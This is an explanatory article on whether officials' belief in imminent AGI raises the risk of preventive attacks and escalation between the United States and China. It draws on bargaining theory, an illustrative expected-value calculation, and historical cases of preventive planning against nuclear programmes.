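# Does belief in imminent AGI make preventive attack and escalation between rivals more likely?

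## What do analysts warn of when officials expect AGI soon?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that would match or exceed humans across a broad range of important tasks. In 2025 and 2026, some security analysts, most of them American, warned that the expectation of AGI could itself cause conflict. They worry that leaders who think AGI is a few years away and will settle the balance of power may turn to sabotage, military strikes, severe trade restrictions or brinkmanship to keep a rival from building it first. The analysts are mainly concerned about the United States and China, both of which have nuclear weapons.

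*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) sets out much of the dispute in five papers. RAND, an American policy research institute, commissioned them with Perry World House, a centre for international affairs at the University of Pennsylvania. Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, because it would shorten the period in which neither side knows what the other has, while Miles Brundage thinks the speed is the danger. James Fearon expects that, even with AGI, the central fact of relations between great powers will still be that each can destroy the other with nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller of RAND wrote the paper that deals most directly with the risk of attack.

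### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI vary, which affects the argument. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines AGI modestly, as systems that reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Mueller's stricter definition requires AGI to perform complex and important tasks better or more efficiently than people do, and to improve itself and create new applications without human help. The strictest definition is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), which requires AGI to equal or better humans in every cognitive domain and surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task".

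That last definition is close to what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call superintelligence, AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

Someone who expects AGI by 2028 under Stokes's definition does not necessarily expect it by then under the Commission's. The argument that AGI will overturn the balance of power rests mostly on the stronger definitions, especially on the idea of systems that improve themselves. An official can start with a plausible date for a modest system and become alarmed about a much more powerful one without noticing the difference.

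### Four beliefs

People who fear a rival's AGI usually believe four things: that AGI is near, that it will be decisive, that the advantage will last, and that the rival may build it first. Someone who holds one of these beliefs does not always hold the others.

Some prominent people believe that AGI is near. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects the first AGI during Donald Trump's second term, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. Brundage forecasts that by 2027 AI will be capable of most economically valuable tasks that people do on a computer. Stokes takes no position on whether or when AGI will come. Believing that AGI is near does not by itself give anyone a reason to attack. A government that expected AGI next year, but thought its effects would resemble those of better office software, would worry about jobs and regulation.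 A near date adds urgency because it leaves less time to catch up, negotiate or build defences.

AGI would be decisive if it gave its first owner a very large advantage in power. In a RAND paper of July 2025, Mueller sorted the hoped-for advantages into four kinds: offensive military and cyber power that other states cannot resist, defences good enough to stop a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics. Fearon doubts that these would let a state dominate a nuclear-armed rival. A defender can hide missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, use decoys and disconnect its control systems from outside networks, and an attacker cannot rehearse a disarming strike in the real world. Since the defender could still answer an invasion with nuclear weapons, even an enormous lead in wealth and conventional arms would give limited leverage. He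 is less sure about cyber operations. A state that alone could find every flaw in its own networks while disabling the enemy's command systems might gain a great deal for a time, but he does not know whether this is realistic.

A large advantage may also be brief. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the dangerous kind of race to the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". A state that expects to copy the leader within a year or two has much less reason to run grave risks. Mueller suggests that China might choose to let the Americans build AGI, then steal or imitate the results and put them to use faster. However, he also notes that a state with AGI might attack its competitors' programmes to preserve its advantage, so even a lead that looks temporary could alarm the state behind.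 The decisiveness belief combines the beliefs that AGI will be decisive and that the advantage will last.

The risk of attack also depends on who leaders believe is ahead in the race. An American leader who is confident of winning has little reason to attack Chinese laboratories, but if leaders in Beijing also expect America to win, they have reason to fear American laboratories. When neither side knows much about the other's work, both may think they are losing. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed comparably to some of OpenAI's best at a much lower reported cost. According to TIME, this overturned a widespread assumption in Washington that the American lead was comfortable.

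### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A preventive attack uses force, sabotage or cyberattack now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In June 1981, for example, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would eventually give Iraq nuclear weapons. A pre-emptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker thinks is about to happen. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on 5 June 1967, after Egypt massed troops in Sinai, although historians disagree about whether Egypt meant to attack.

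Newspapers and officials often confuse "preventive" with "preemptive". Stokes's study discusses preventive strikes on Chinese data centres, meant to stop China from reaching AGI first. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an angry reply in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, accuses him of floating a "preemptive strike". The difference matters because a state that strikes first against an imminent assault has a much stronger claim to self-defence than one that strikes at a capability its rival does not yet have.

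Mueller regards preventive attack as the path to conflict most relevant to the AGI race. Scholars usually reserve "preventive war" for cases where a state goes to war because fighting now looks better than fighting later. Mueller's category is broader and includes any hostile act outside normal peaceful competition that is meant to weaken an adversary ahead of a possible conflict, even deniable sabotage. Such an act could lead to pre-emption, because a state whose laboratories have been attacked once may conclude that a larger attack is coming and strike first.

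### The actions feared

Analysts fear four kinds of action, which differ in violence and in how easily the victim can tell who is responsible.

Sabotage is the quietest form of attack that analysts warn of. Mueller lists possible targets including laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build or finance them, and possible means including cyberattack, manipulation and assassination. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that Stokes's options include physical infiltration and cyberattack against a leading state's AGI systems. He thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Hendrycks and his co-authors go further and propose making the threat of sabotage the basis of a deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Covert action appeals to attackers because a victim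 who cannot identify the culprit can hardly threaten to punish it.

Stokes calls military strikes on data centres the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate. He treats them as a last resort for which the United States should prepare, but does not predict that it will use them. TechRadar's reporter misread him as saying that AGI is inevitable, a question the study declines to judge. Iranian missiles have already hit data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud business, in a war unrelated to a race for AGI.

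Extreme export controls would cut a rival off from the advanced chips it needs. They involve no force, and Mueller's definition of preventive attack would not ordinarily cover them, but the targeted state may see them as an attempt to keep it permanently weak. TIME describes a Paris session of *Intelligence Rising*, a simulation in which twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played out the AGI race. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator then told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which has the world's most advanced chip factories. The game shows how export controls could lead to escalation, but it is not evidence of how likely that is, because its designers built into the rules their own view that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous.

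Expecting AGI soon could also lead a state to move first in a crisis that began over something else. Brundage warns that a state may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it believes its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Fear of AGI would do the most harm in this case, but Fearon thinks this is also where the fear is least justified. Some wartime attacks on AI facilities would have other motives. Mueller notes that in a fight over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry simply to hurt its economy or armed forces.

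### Why beliefs may matter more than facts

Mueller himself does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumes that major economies, armed forces and governments will need more than a few years after that to absorb it. He still takes the danger seriously, arguing that what decision-makers believe about the speed of progress towards AGI and the consequences of reaching it matters more for deterrence and stability than the actual speed and consequences.

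He argues that the AI race would produce a conflict that would not otherwise have happened only if it gave some leaders a new or stronger motive for using force and deterrence then failed, meaning that those leaders decided force was a good idea given its likely consequences and risks. Both conditions depend on what leaders believe, and outsiders will find it hard to monitor progress towards AGI precisely. A government could therefore attack a programme that was ten years from success or ignore one that was a month away.

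Mueller's claim has limits, because facts still shape beliefs, though imperfectly. A run of disappointing models would calm some officials, and a spectacular one would alarm them. Facts also determine what happens after an attack, including whether it delays the rival at all. The claim doesn't establish how many leaders hold the alarming beliefs, or how firmly.

### Who holds the beliefs

The clearest official statement came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China. Its first recommendation that year was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted the government to have broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give the AI industry a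 "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that decides whose orders suppliers must fill first. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, defended the idea to Reuters by arguing that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power (Martina and Tong, 2024, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*). The Commission can only advise, and it called for a race rather than an attack, but its comparison with the project that built the atomic bomb shows how decisive it expected AGI to be.

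In 2022, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, had already begun a classified planning exercise for the possible arrival of AGI. Sullivan told TIME that officials from the Defense, State, Energy and Commerce departments, among others, met in the Situation Room and tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves. The exercise is weaker evidence of officials expecting AGI soon than the Commission's call is, because a careful government would plan for AGI even if it didn't believe AGI was near.

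The Trump administration shows why the four beliefs need to be considered separately. In January 2025 David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, said it should be unacceptable to any American that China could outcompete the United States in AI and reap the economic and military benefits. In July Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Both statements express fear of the rival and a belief that AI is very important. But Dean Ball, who worked on the administration's AI plan until August 2025, told TIME that most of his colleagues thought the idea of AI rapidly improving itself into something far more powerful was overblown and unlikely. They wanted to win the AI race but did not accept the scenario that makes losing it look fatal.

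All of these statements are American, so they are weak evidence of the views of Chinese leaders, who would have to order any preventive attack on American laboratories. Mueller cautions that Chinese leaders may have no interest in such an attack and may doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

### The argument in steps

Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt states to go to war to secure its advantages or deny them to rivals, supposing that the technology's enthusiasts are right about its power. The warning needs less than that, since it supposes only that leaders think the enthusiasts are right. Its conclusion is also comparative. An attack could become more likely and remain improbable, and RAND analysts including Burdette and Mueller have argued that AI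 probably will not cause the next big war. With those qualifications, the argument runs:

1. The leaders of a powerful state believe that AGI will arrive within a few years.
2. They believe that the first state to have it will gain a very large advantage in military and economic power.
3. They believe that this advantage will last, so that a state which comes second can neither catch up nor protect itself.
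4. They believe that a rival may get there first.
5. They doubt that the rival would keep any promise of restraint once it had AGI.
6. They believe that sabotage, a strike, a chip embargo or an early move in a crisis could stop or slow the rival, at a lower cost than that of losing the race.
7. Leaders who believe all this have a stronger motive to attack or escalate than leaders who do not, and a rival who suspects them of believing it has a stronger motive to move first.
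8. Therefore, where leaders already hold the other beliefs, the belief that AGI is near makes preventive attack and escalation more likely.

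## Why might a state that fears a rival's AGI decide to attack?

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agreed on how a war would end could both be better off settling on those terms without fighting. Anyone who expects a state to attack over a rival's AGI therefore has to explain both why the AGI would frighten that state and why the two sides would fail to reach such a settlement.

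In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon, who now doubts that AGI would let one state dominate a nuclear-armed rival, gave the standard account of how rational leaders can end up at war. In his example, two states are arguing over $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each on average. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides cA and cB (as shares of the prize), both prefer to war any deal that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. This range widens as the costs of war rise.

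Leaders may miss this range because each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not. If both states in the example are sure they would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Talking may not help, since both gain by exaggerating. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence, but it could not have explained its plan for winning without spoiling it.

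### Promises that a stronger rival cannot keep

Fearon's other explanation, the commitment problem, matters more for AGI. It arises when a deal would suit both sides, but one will later have reason to break it and nobody can enforce it.

Suppose state A is about to become much stronger than state B. In each period, A makes a demand, and B can accept it or fight. A wants to avoid being attacked while it is still weak, so it offers B generous terms, perhaps conceding everything in dispute for now. But A cannot commit to staying generous. Once it is stronger, it will raise its demands until B only just prefers giving in to fighting, and B can foresee this. If B expects its loss of power to be large compared with the damage it would suffer in a war, nothing A can offer today makes up for the worse terms later, so B attacks now.

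In this account, B attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. A government that expected a rival to dictate terms on trade, territory and alliances for years could therefore attack the rival's AGI project even if it didn't believe the rival meant to conquer it. It also doesn't need to think the rival's leaders are especially aggressive, because it expects any government with that much leverage to use it. Fearon also points out that B would have no reason to attack early if it could commit itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms. Nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike might make such a threat believable.

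Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a change in power has to be to make a state prefer war now. In the simplest version of his model, a patient state prefers to fight now if s(1 − w) > w, where w is the fraction of the stakes that war would destroy and s is the coming rise in the rival's chance of winning. If war would destroy a tenth of the stakes, the rise has to be more than about 11 percentage points. If it would destroy a fifth, the rise has to be more than 25 points, and if it would destroy half, more than 100 points, which is impossible. A state that expected any attack to end in all-out nuclear war would therefore never attack on these grounds, so its leaders would have to believe that they could keep the attack limited.

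The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Powell compares how much power shifts in a single period with how much the two states gain by avoiding war. If the same shift took twenty years, the rising state could keep its rival content with a series of smaller concessions. The beliefs that AGI is near and that its effects will be sudden matter for this reason. A powerful technology that spread slowly through both countries would leave time for bargaining.

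Powell finds the same mechanism in pre-emptive war. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that negotiates instead shifts power to its enemy by giving it the chance to strike first. Power also shifts when a state concedes something that is itself a source of strength, such as the Golan Heights. A state that gave up advanced chips or data centres in a deal would be weaker in the next negotiation. In Powell's model, though, such a concession leads to war only if it causes a large, sudden shift in power, so a gradual exchange of limits need not fail.

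He also describes a different reason for attacking, which is that a state may decide a single war to remove a threat would be cheaper than paying to deter a rival every year, forever. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. Governments that expected to spend heavily on an AI race for decades might also come to see war as cheaper.

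These models show when an attack could make sense to rational leaders, but they don't predict that one will happen. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and likens explaining why a particular dispute ended in war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Many states have watched a rival grow stronger without using force against it.

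### The same problem with superintelligence

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies both of Fearon's explanations to superintelligence, which he thinks would be more dangerous to the balance of power than any ordinary new weapon. Secrecy is a problem because satellites can show a data centre's size but not which algorithms it is running. Outsiders will know even less once companies keep their best models for internal use. Spies inside the leading project could reduce this uncertainty.

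Delaney is more worried that a country with superintelligence could not be held to its promises. Governments keep treaties partly because a state that breaks them loses trade and military partners. Delaney thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone has a better than even chance of gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", and nobody could then punish it for breaking its word. Other governments would depend entirely on its goodwill. He concludes that they could have a strong self-interested case for going to war beforehand. He calls this war pre-emptive, though the usual term would be preventive.

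*AI takeoff and nuclear war* reaches a similar conclusion about a state that is falling far behind. It adds that if new technology made attacking much easier than defending, even a state with a comfortable lead might strike a rival to stop it from developing something dangerous.

Delaney argues that a rival's success is intolerable because nothing guarantees how the rival would use its AGI. If the winner could convincingly promise to leave other countries alone and share the wealth, other governments would much prefer that to risking nuclear war. He suggests looking for ways to make such a promise credible. Better lie detection might show whether leaders meant to honour a treaty, and a superintelligence that refused to help its own country subjugate others would reassure other governments. Neither exists yet in a form that a frightened government could rely on.

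His other suggestion, more openness about what AI systems can do, addresses secrecy but not the commitment problem. It could even make an attack more likely. Powell notes that states sometimes fight because they have learned enough about an adversary to decide they would rather fight it than accommodate it, as Britain did with Hitler in 1939. Delaney accepts that a government might become more worried when it saw how far its rival had progressed.

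The argument depends most on whether superintelligence would be decisive. One reader, who had looked into the question earlier the same year, replied to Delaney that the chance was below 10 per cent, because undermining a nuclear deterrent or building weapons capable of decisive victory would be extremely hard. The reader also expected governments to be sceptical and to consider a rival's superintelligence far from a good enough reason for war. Another reader expected superintelligence to look like a harmless commercial product and to gain military uses gradually, much as computers did. These are brief blog comments, and the first reader's figure is as much a personal judgement as Delaney's. But if the second reader is right, there would be no sudden shift in power to create a commitment problem.

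### Leaders who wrongly think that attack is easy

The argument so far assumes that leaders judge their situation correctly. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, argues that a mistake about warfare was a main cause of the First World War. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger, as wars from the American Civil War to the Russo-Japanese War had shown, but European generals and politicians still expected short wars that the attacker would win. The French commander Ferdinand Foch claimed that better guns helped the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attacked 1,000 and everyone fired once a minute, the attackers would fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, and with guns that fired ten times as fast they would fire 10,000 more. His arithmetic is correct, but it ignores that the defenders would be shooting from trenches at men crossing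 open ground.

Van Evera expects states to behave more dangerously when attack has the advantage, and in much the same way when their leaders only believe it does. Small changes in military strength seem to matter more, so a state gains more by moving first and loses more by letting a rival catch up. Governments become more aggressive and have less time for diplomacy. They also guard their secrets more closely, and this secrecy makes it harder for rivals to correct their mistakes about each other.

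Historians and political scientists dispute this account of 1914. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues that German leaders neither misjudged modern war nor attacked out of fear that their enemies would move first. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first caused the war by itself, since the same governments had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), Van Evera defended the broader claim that war is more likely when conquest is easy, using cases from Europe, ancient China and the United States. Given this dispute, 1914 is weak evidence that mistaken beliefs about technology start wars, though it remains plausible that leaders who overrate the power of attack will be readier to risk one.

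Leaders could make this mistake about AGI in two ways. They could overestimate what a rival's AGI could do to them, for example by assuming it would find every missile submarine. They could also overestimate how easily their own hackers or missiles could stop the rival's project. A government that made both mistakes would believe it faced a terrible threat that it could easily stop.

### How defensive measures frighten a rival

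Even governments that want only to be safe can alarm each other, because the steps a state takes to make itself safer often leave other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, calls this the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also threaten German trade and colonies. AI poses the same problem, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own networks so that engineers can repair them can also find flaws in a rival's.

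Fearon objects that the security dilemma does not explain war by itself, because two frightened states still have reason to look for a bargain. A full explanation must also account for why they fail to find one. The two ideas are compatible if the security dilemma explains why each side fears the other's AI programme, and the commitment problem explains why reassurances don't remove that fear.

Jervis also explains why some states can live with that fear more easily than others. He uses Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they cooperate to trap a stag. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest go hungry. A hunter who will starve without food that day may chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions, while a well-fed hunter can wait. In the same way, a state that could survive being cheated does not have to act at the first ambiguous sign of danger. The choice depends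 on how vulnerable leaders feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are. When American officials argued about whether to rush to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country could safely let the Soviet Union take the lead for a time, while advocates thought this would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how these beliefs combine. Compare attacking now with doing nothing, and suppose that attacking looks better when

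b × d × L > C.

Here b is the probability leaders give to the rival getting AGI first and that AGI proving decisive. d is the share of this danger that an attack would remove. L is the loss they would suffer if the danger came true, and C is the expected loss from attacking, including the chance of nuclear retaliation. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities.

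Suppose a state would lose L = 100 if its rival got decisive AGI and C = 20 by attacking, and that an attack would halve the danger, so d = 0.5. The probability that the rival gets decisive AGI, b, is the product of three probabilities: that AGI is near, that the rival gets it first if it is near, and that it is decisive if both of those are true. Calm leaders might estimate these at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, which gives b = 0.1. An attack would then reduce the expected loss from the rival's AGI by 5, which is less than the 20 lost by attacking, so they don't attack. Alarmed leaders might estimate them at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85, which gives b of about 0.6. An attack would then reduce that expected loss by about 31, so they attack.

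| Leaders' beliefs | Near | Rival first | Decisive | b | d | b × d × L | Attack if C = 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 5 | No |
| Alarmed | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 31 | Yes |
| Alarmed, but an attack only delays the rival | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.2 | 12 | No |
| Alarmed, but AGI is probably not decisive | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 4 | No |
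| Calm, except that AGI is very likely near | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 9 | No |
| Alarmed, except that AGI may not be near | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.5 | 17 | No |

The alarmed leaders change their minds if they think an attack would only delay the rival, since destroying data centres leaves the scientists and their knowledge in place and the rival can build again. With d at 0.2, even leaders who were certain of the danger would only break even by attacking. The alarmed leaders also change their minds if they put the chance that AGI would be decisive at 0.1 and keep every other belief.

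The last two rows are about the belief that AGI is near. Calm leaders who become 90 per cent sure of it still don't attack, and wouldn't even if they were certain. Alarmed leaders who become less sure of it stop wanting to attack. In this example, a short timeline changes the decision only for leaders who already think the rival is ahead and its lead would be decisive. But events rarely change one belief at a time. A single impressive model from a rival's laboratory could persuade leaders both that AGI is close and that the rival will get there first.

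The calculation leaves out the possibility that an attack could make the danger worse by convincing the rival that it needs AGI no matter what, in which case d would be negative. It also treats waiting as a one-time choice, when leaders who are unsure can wait a year and look again. That is a good reason to wait if the rival's progress is slow and visible. The reason is weaker if leaders expect a sudden leap, because they may lose the chance to act before the evidence is clear.

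### The trap in racing

Many people who fear a rival's AGI would rather build AGI first than attack the rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for an American race to superintelligence rests on assumptions that count against racing. These are that superintelligence will give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, care most about survival and understand what is at stake. The paper examines what else would be true if these assumptions held, without arguing that they do.

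If Americans have reason to fear a Chinese superintelligence, Chinese and Russian leaders have the same reason to fear an American one. They would see a project that seemed likely to neutralise their nuclear weapons as a threat to their existence, and they might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could race without a serious risk of war in only three situations. Its rivals might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then they would not be racing and America would have less reason to race. It might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely for a project that needs enormous buildings, power supplies and staff. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that nobody could slow down for safety without risking defeat.

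If China can steal the results of American AGI research, the United States loses its lead, but security good enough to prevent the theft gives China a stronger motive to attack.

Two further dangers would remain even if nobody attacked. A system able to overpower the armed forces of great powers would be just as dangerous to its owner if the owner lost control of it, and the rapid improvement needed to give one country a decisive lead would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have an overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, which could undermine the democracy it was meant to defend.

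Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it believed the other would too. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their definition of the dilemma implies that it gets 2 and the other gets 0, although the paper's table, read in the usual way, reverses these two figures. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same. This is why they think a system for checking compliance could work even if it were far from perfect.

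The result depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only one who holds back. If that payoff is −100 instead of 0, and the others stay the same, a state needs to be about 93 per cent confident that its rival will hold back too. The paper assumes a decisive advantage, which suggests that being left behind would be very bad. Its other assumptions make a race very bad too, which lowers the required confidence, but the payoffs of 0 and 1 still make cooperation look easier than it would be for leaders who believed the premise. Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which a government concerned only with its own survival would race despite the danger, because it saw a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China would build one if it held back.

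Their argument shows that anyone who justifies a race by saying superintelligence will be decisive should expect rivals to react violently. It is weaker as a prediction of what rivals would do, because a government may regard a project as a threat to its existence and still have better options than bombing it.

### What else a frightened state could do

Comparing an attack only with doing nothing makes the attack look better than it should. For the alarmed leaders in the worked example, an attack brings a benefit of about 31 and a loss of 20, for a net gain of about 11. If another policy removed only 30 per cent of the danger but brought a loss of just 5, its benefit would be about 18 and its net gain about 13. The leaders should therefore choose it, even though it is less effective. These numbers are also illustrative, but the point holds whenever attacking is risky and the alternatives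 bring only small losses.

The most obvious alternative to attacking is to race. A government that is behind can spend more, recruit more researchers and buy or make more chips. This is the most likely response from a country that already has strong laboratories, and it is legal. But it worsens the security dilemma, because each extra data centre gives the rival another reason to feel threatened.

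A state may find it easier to steal a rival's AI than to attack. If it copied a leading model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, it could close much of the gap at little cost. Soviet spies obtained important information from the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. Katzke and Futerman think perfect security is impossible because people make mistakes, take bribes and change their loyalties. They add that moving the work to a few isolated sites to prevent theft would make it more vulnerable to a single military attack.

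A state can also make itself harder to hurt by disconnecting important systems from outside networks, repairing its software and making its nuclear forces harder to find. In the worked example, halving the loss that the alarmed leaders expect, from 100 to 50, reduces the value of an attack from about 31 to about 15, and they no longer attack. Jervis considers such measures especially useful when they protect a state without helping it to threaten anyone. A country that became safe by growing much stronger than everyone else would leave its neighbours as frightened as before. Defensive measures appeal less to leaders who believe that superintelligence would defeat any defence, although they would have to be very sure of this to prefer a war.

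The remaining option is bargaining, despite the commitment problem. Fearon points out that a rising state has reason to limit its new strength or hand some of it over, since this may save it from attack. European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. With AI, states might share access to the most capable systems or accept limits on computing power that other countries could check. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* recommends agreements to share power as well as wealth, because many people and institutions value control and would not accept money instead.

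Such agreements take time to negotiate, and leaders who expect AGI within two or three years may not think they have that long. AI might eventually help by inspecting weapons programmes without revealing their secrets, or by acting as a judge that both sides trust. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* predicts that the risk of war will rise before governments have tools like these that they trust.

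## How have states acted when a rival seemed close to a decisive weapon?

No government has openly attacked a rival to stop it from building AGI, so the nearest evidence comes from efforts to stop rivals from building nuclear weapons. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites in countries that had no nuclear weapons. Most took place during existing wars, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway between 1942 and 1944. Governments also planned many attacks that they never carried out.

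### The Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb until August 1949, and for years afterwards it had far more bombs than the Soviet Union. The historian Marc Trachtenberg calls this advantage a "wasting asset". Some Americans wanted to use it before it disappeared. According to the historian Gian Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread in the American military after 1945, but its advocates often spoke cryptically because striking first went against a powerful national ideal.

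The first Soviet test surprised American intelligence, which had thought 1953 was the most likely date. In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them. The Soviet Union could reach American cities only by sending bombers on one-way missions or hiding bombs in merchant ships. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned his speech.

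Many officials found an unprovoked attack morally unacceptable and doubted that it would work. A committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. NSC 68, an April 1950 policy review by Truman's advisers, added that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia after such an attack. Eisenhower raised the question again in 1953, asking whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. By the end of 1954 his government had formally rejected the idea.

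This case is evidence against the view that fear of a rival's new weapon is enough to cause an attack. Hiroshima had already shown what the weapon could do, the rival was hostile, and American officials could see their advantage shrinking. But they expected an attack to start a war they could not keep small, and in Powell's model a war that destructive is not worth starting even to prevent a large loss of power.

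### China, 1963 to 1964

Kennedy's government considered attacking China more seriously. One adviser recalled that the president expected the first Chinese nuclear test to be the "most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what his officials considered.

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to coerce China, from propaganda and sabotage to a blockade, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, thought overt force unrealistic because China might sign a test ban under pressure and then ignore it, and because an attack without at least Soviet approval could bring retaliation and a wider war. Kennedy therefore tried to enlist Moscow. In July he told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader,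 would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev refused to discuss it and predicted that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained".

American planning continued without him. At the end of July a senior Pentagon official asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to bomb the Chinese sites with conventional weapons. The plan they finished in December required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy, who wanted to avoid another failure like the Bay of Pigs, asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men to sites so deep inside China without being shot down.

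Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, questioned whether the danger justified attacking China's nuclear programme. In October 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not "alter the real relations of power among the major states", since the United States could strike China but China could not strike American territory. When he examined the military options the following April, he noted that American intelligence might not have found all the important sites. A successful strike would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia, and much of the world would condemn the attack.

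On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he agreed the same day. He was campaigning as the candidate of peace, which may have influenced him. The advisers left open an attack if war broke out for other reasons, or a joint operation with the Soviet Union. Ten days later, the Soviet ambassador showed no interest in a joint operation. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

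American officials then discovered that they had badly misunderstood the programme. Analysts had assumed that China would use plutonium, and they had mistaken a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The bomb actually used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, a plant that Robert Johnson had thought unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish. He had suggested that saboteurs might be able to destroy Baotou, but destroying only that plant would have left Lanzhou intact. On the day before the test, CIA scientists conceded that it could happen at any time but still allowed six to eight months for it.

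### Iraq, 1981 and 2003

Israel had a much easier target in 1981, because its air force could destroy Osirak, the reactor at the centre of Iraq's nuclear programme, in a single raid. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, said that without the raid Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not go to war with Israel in response.

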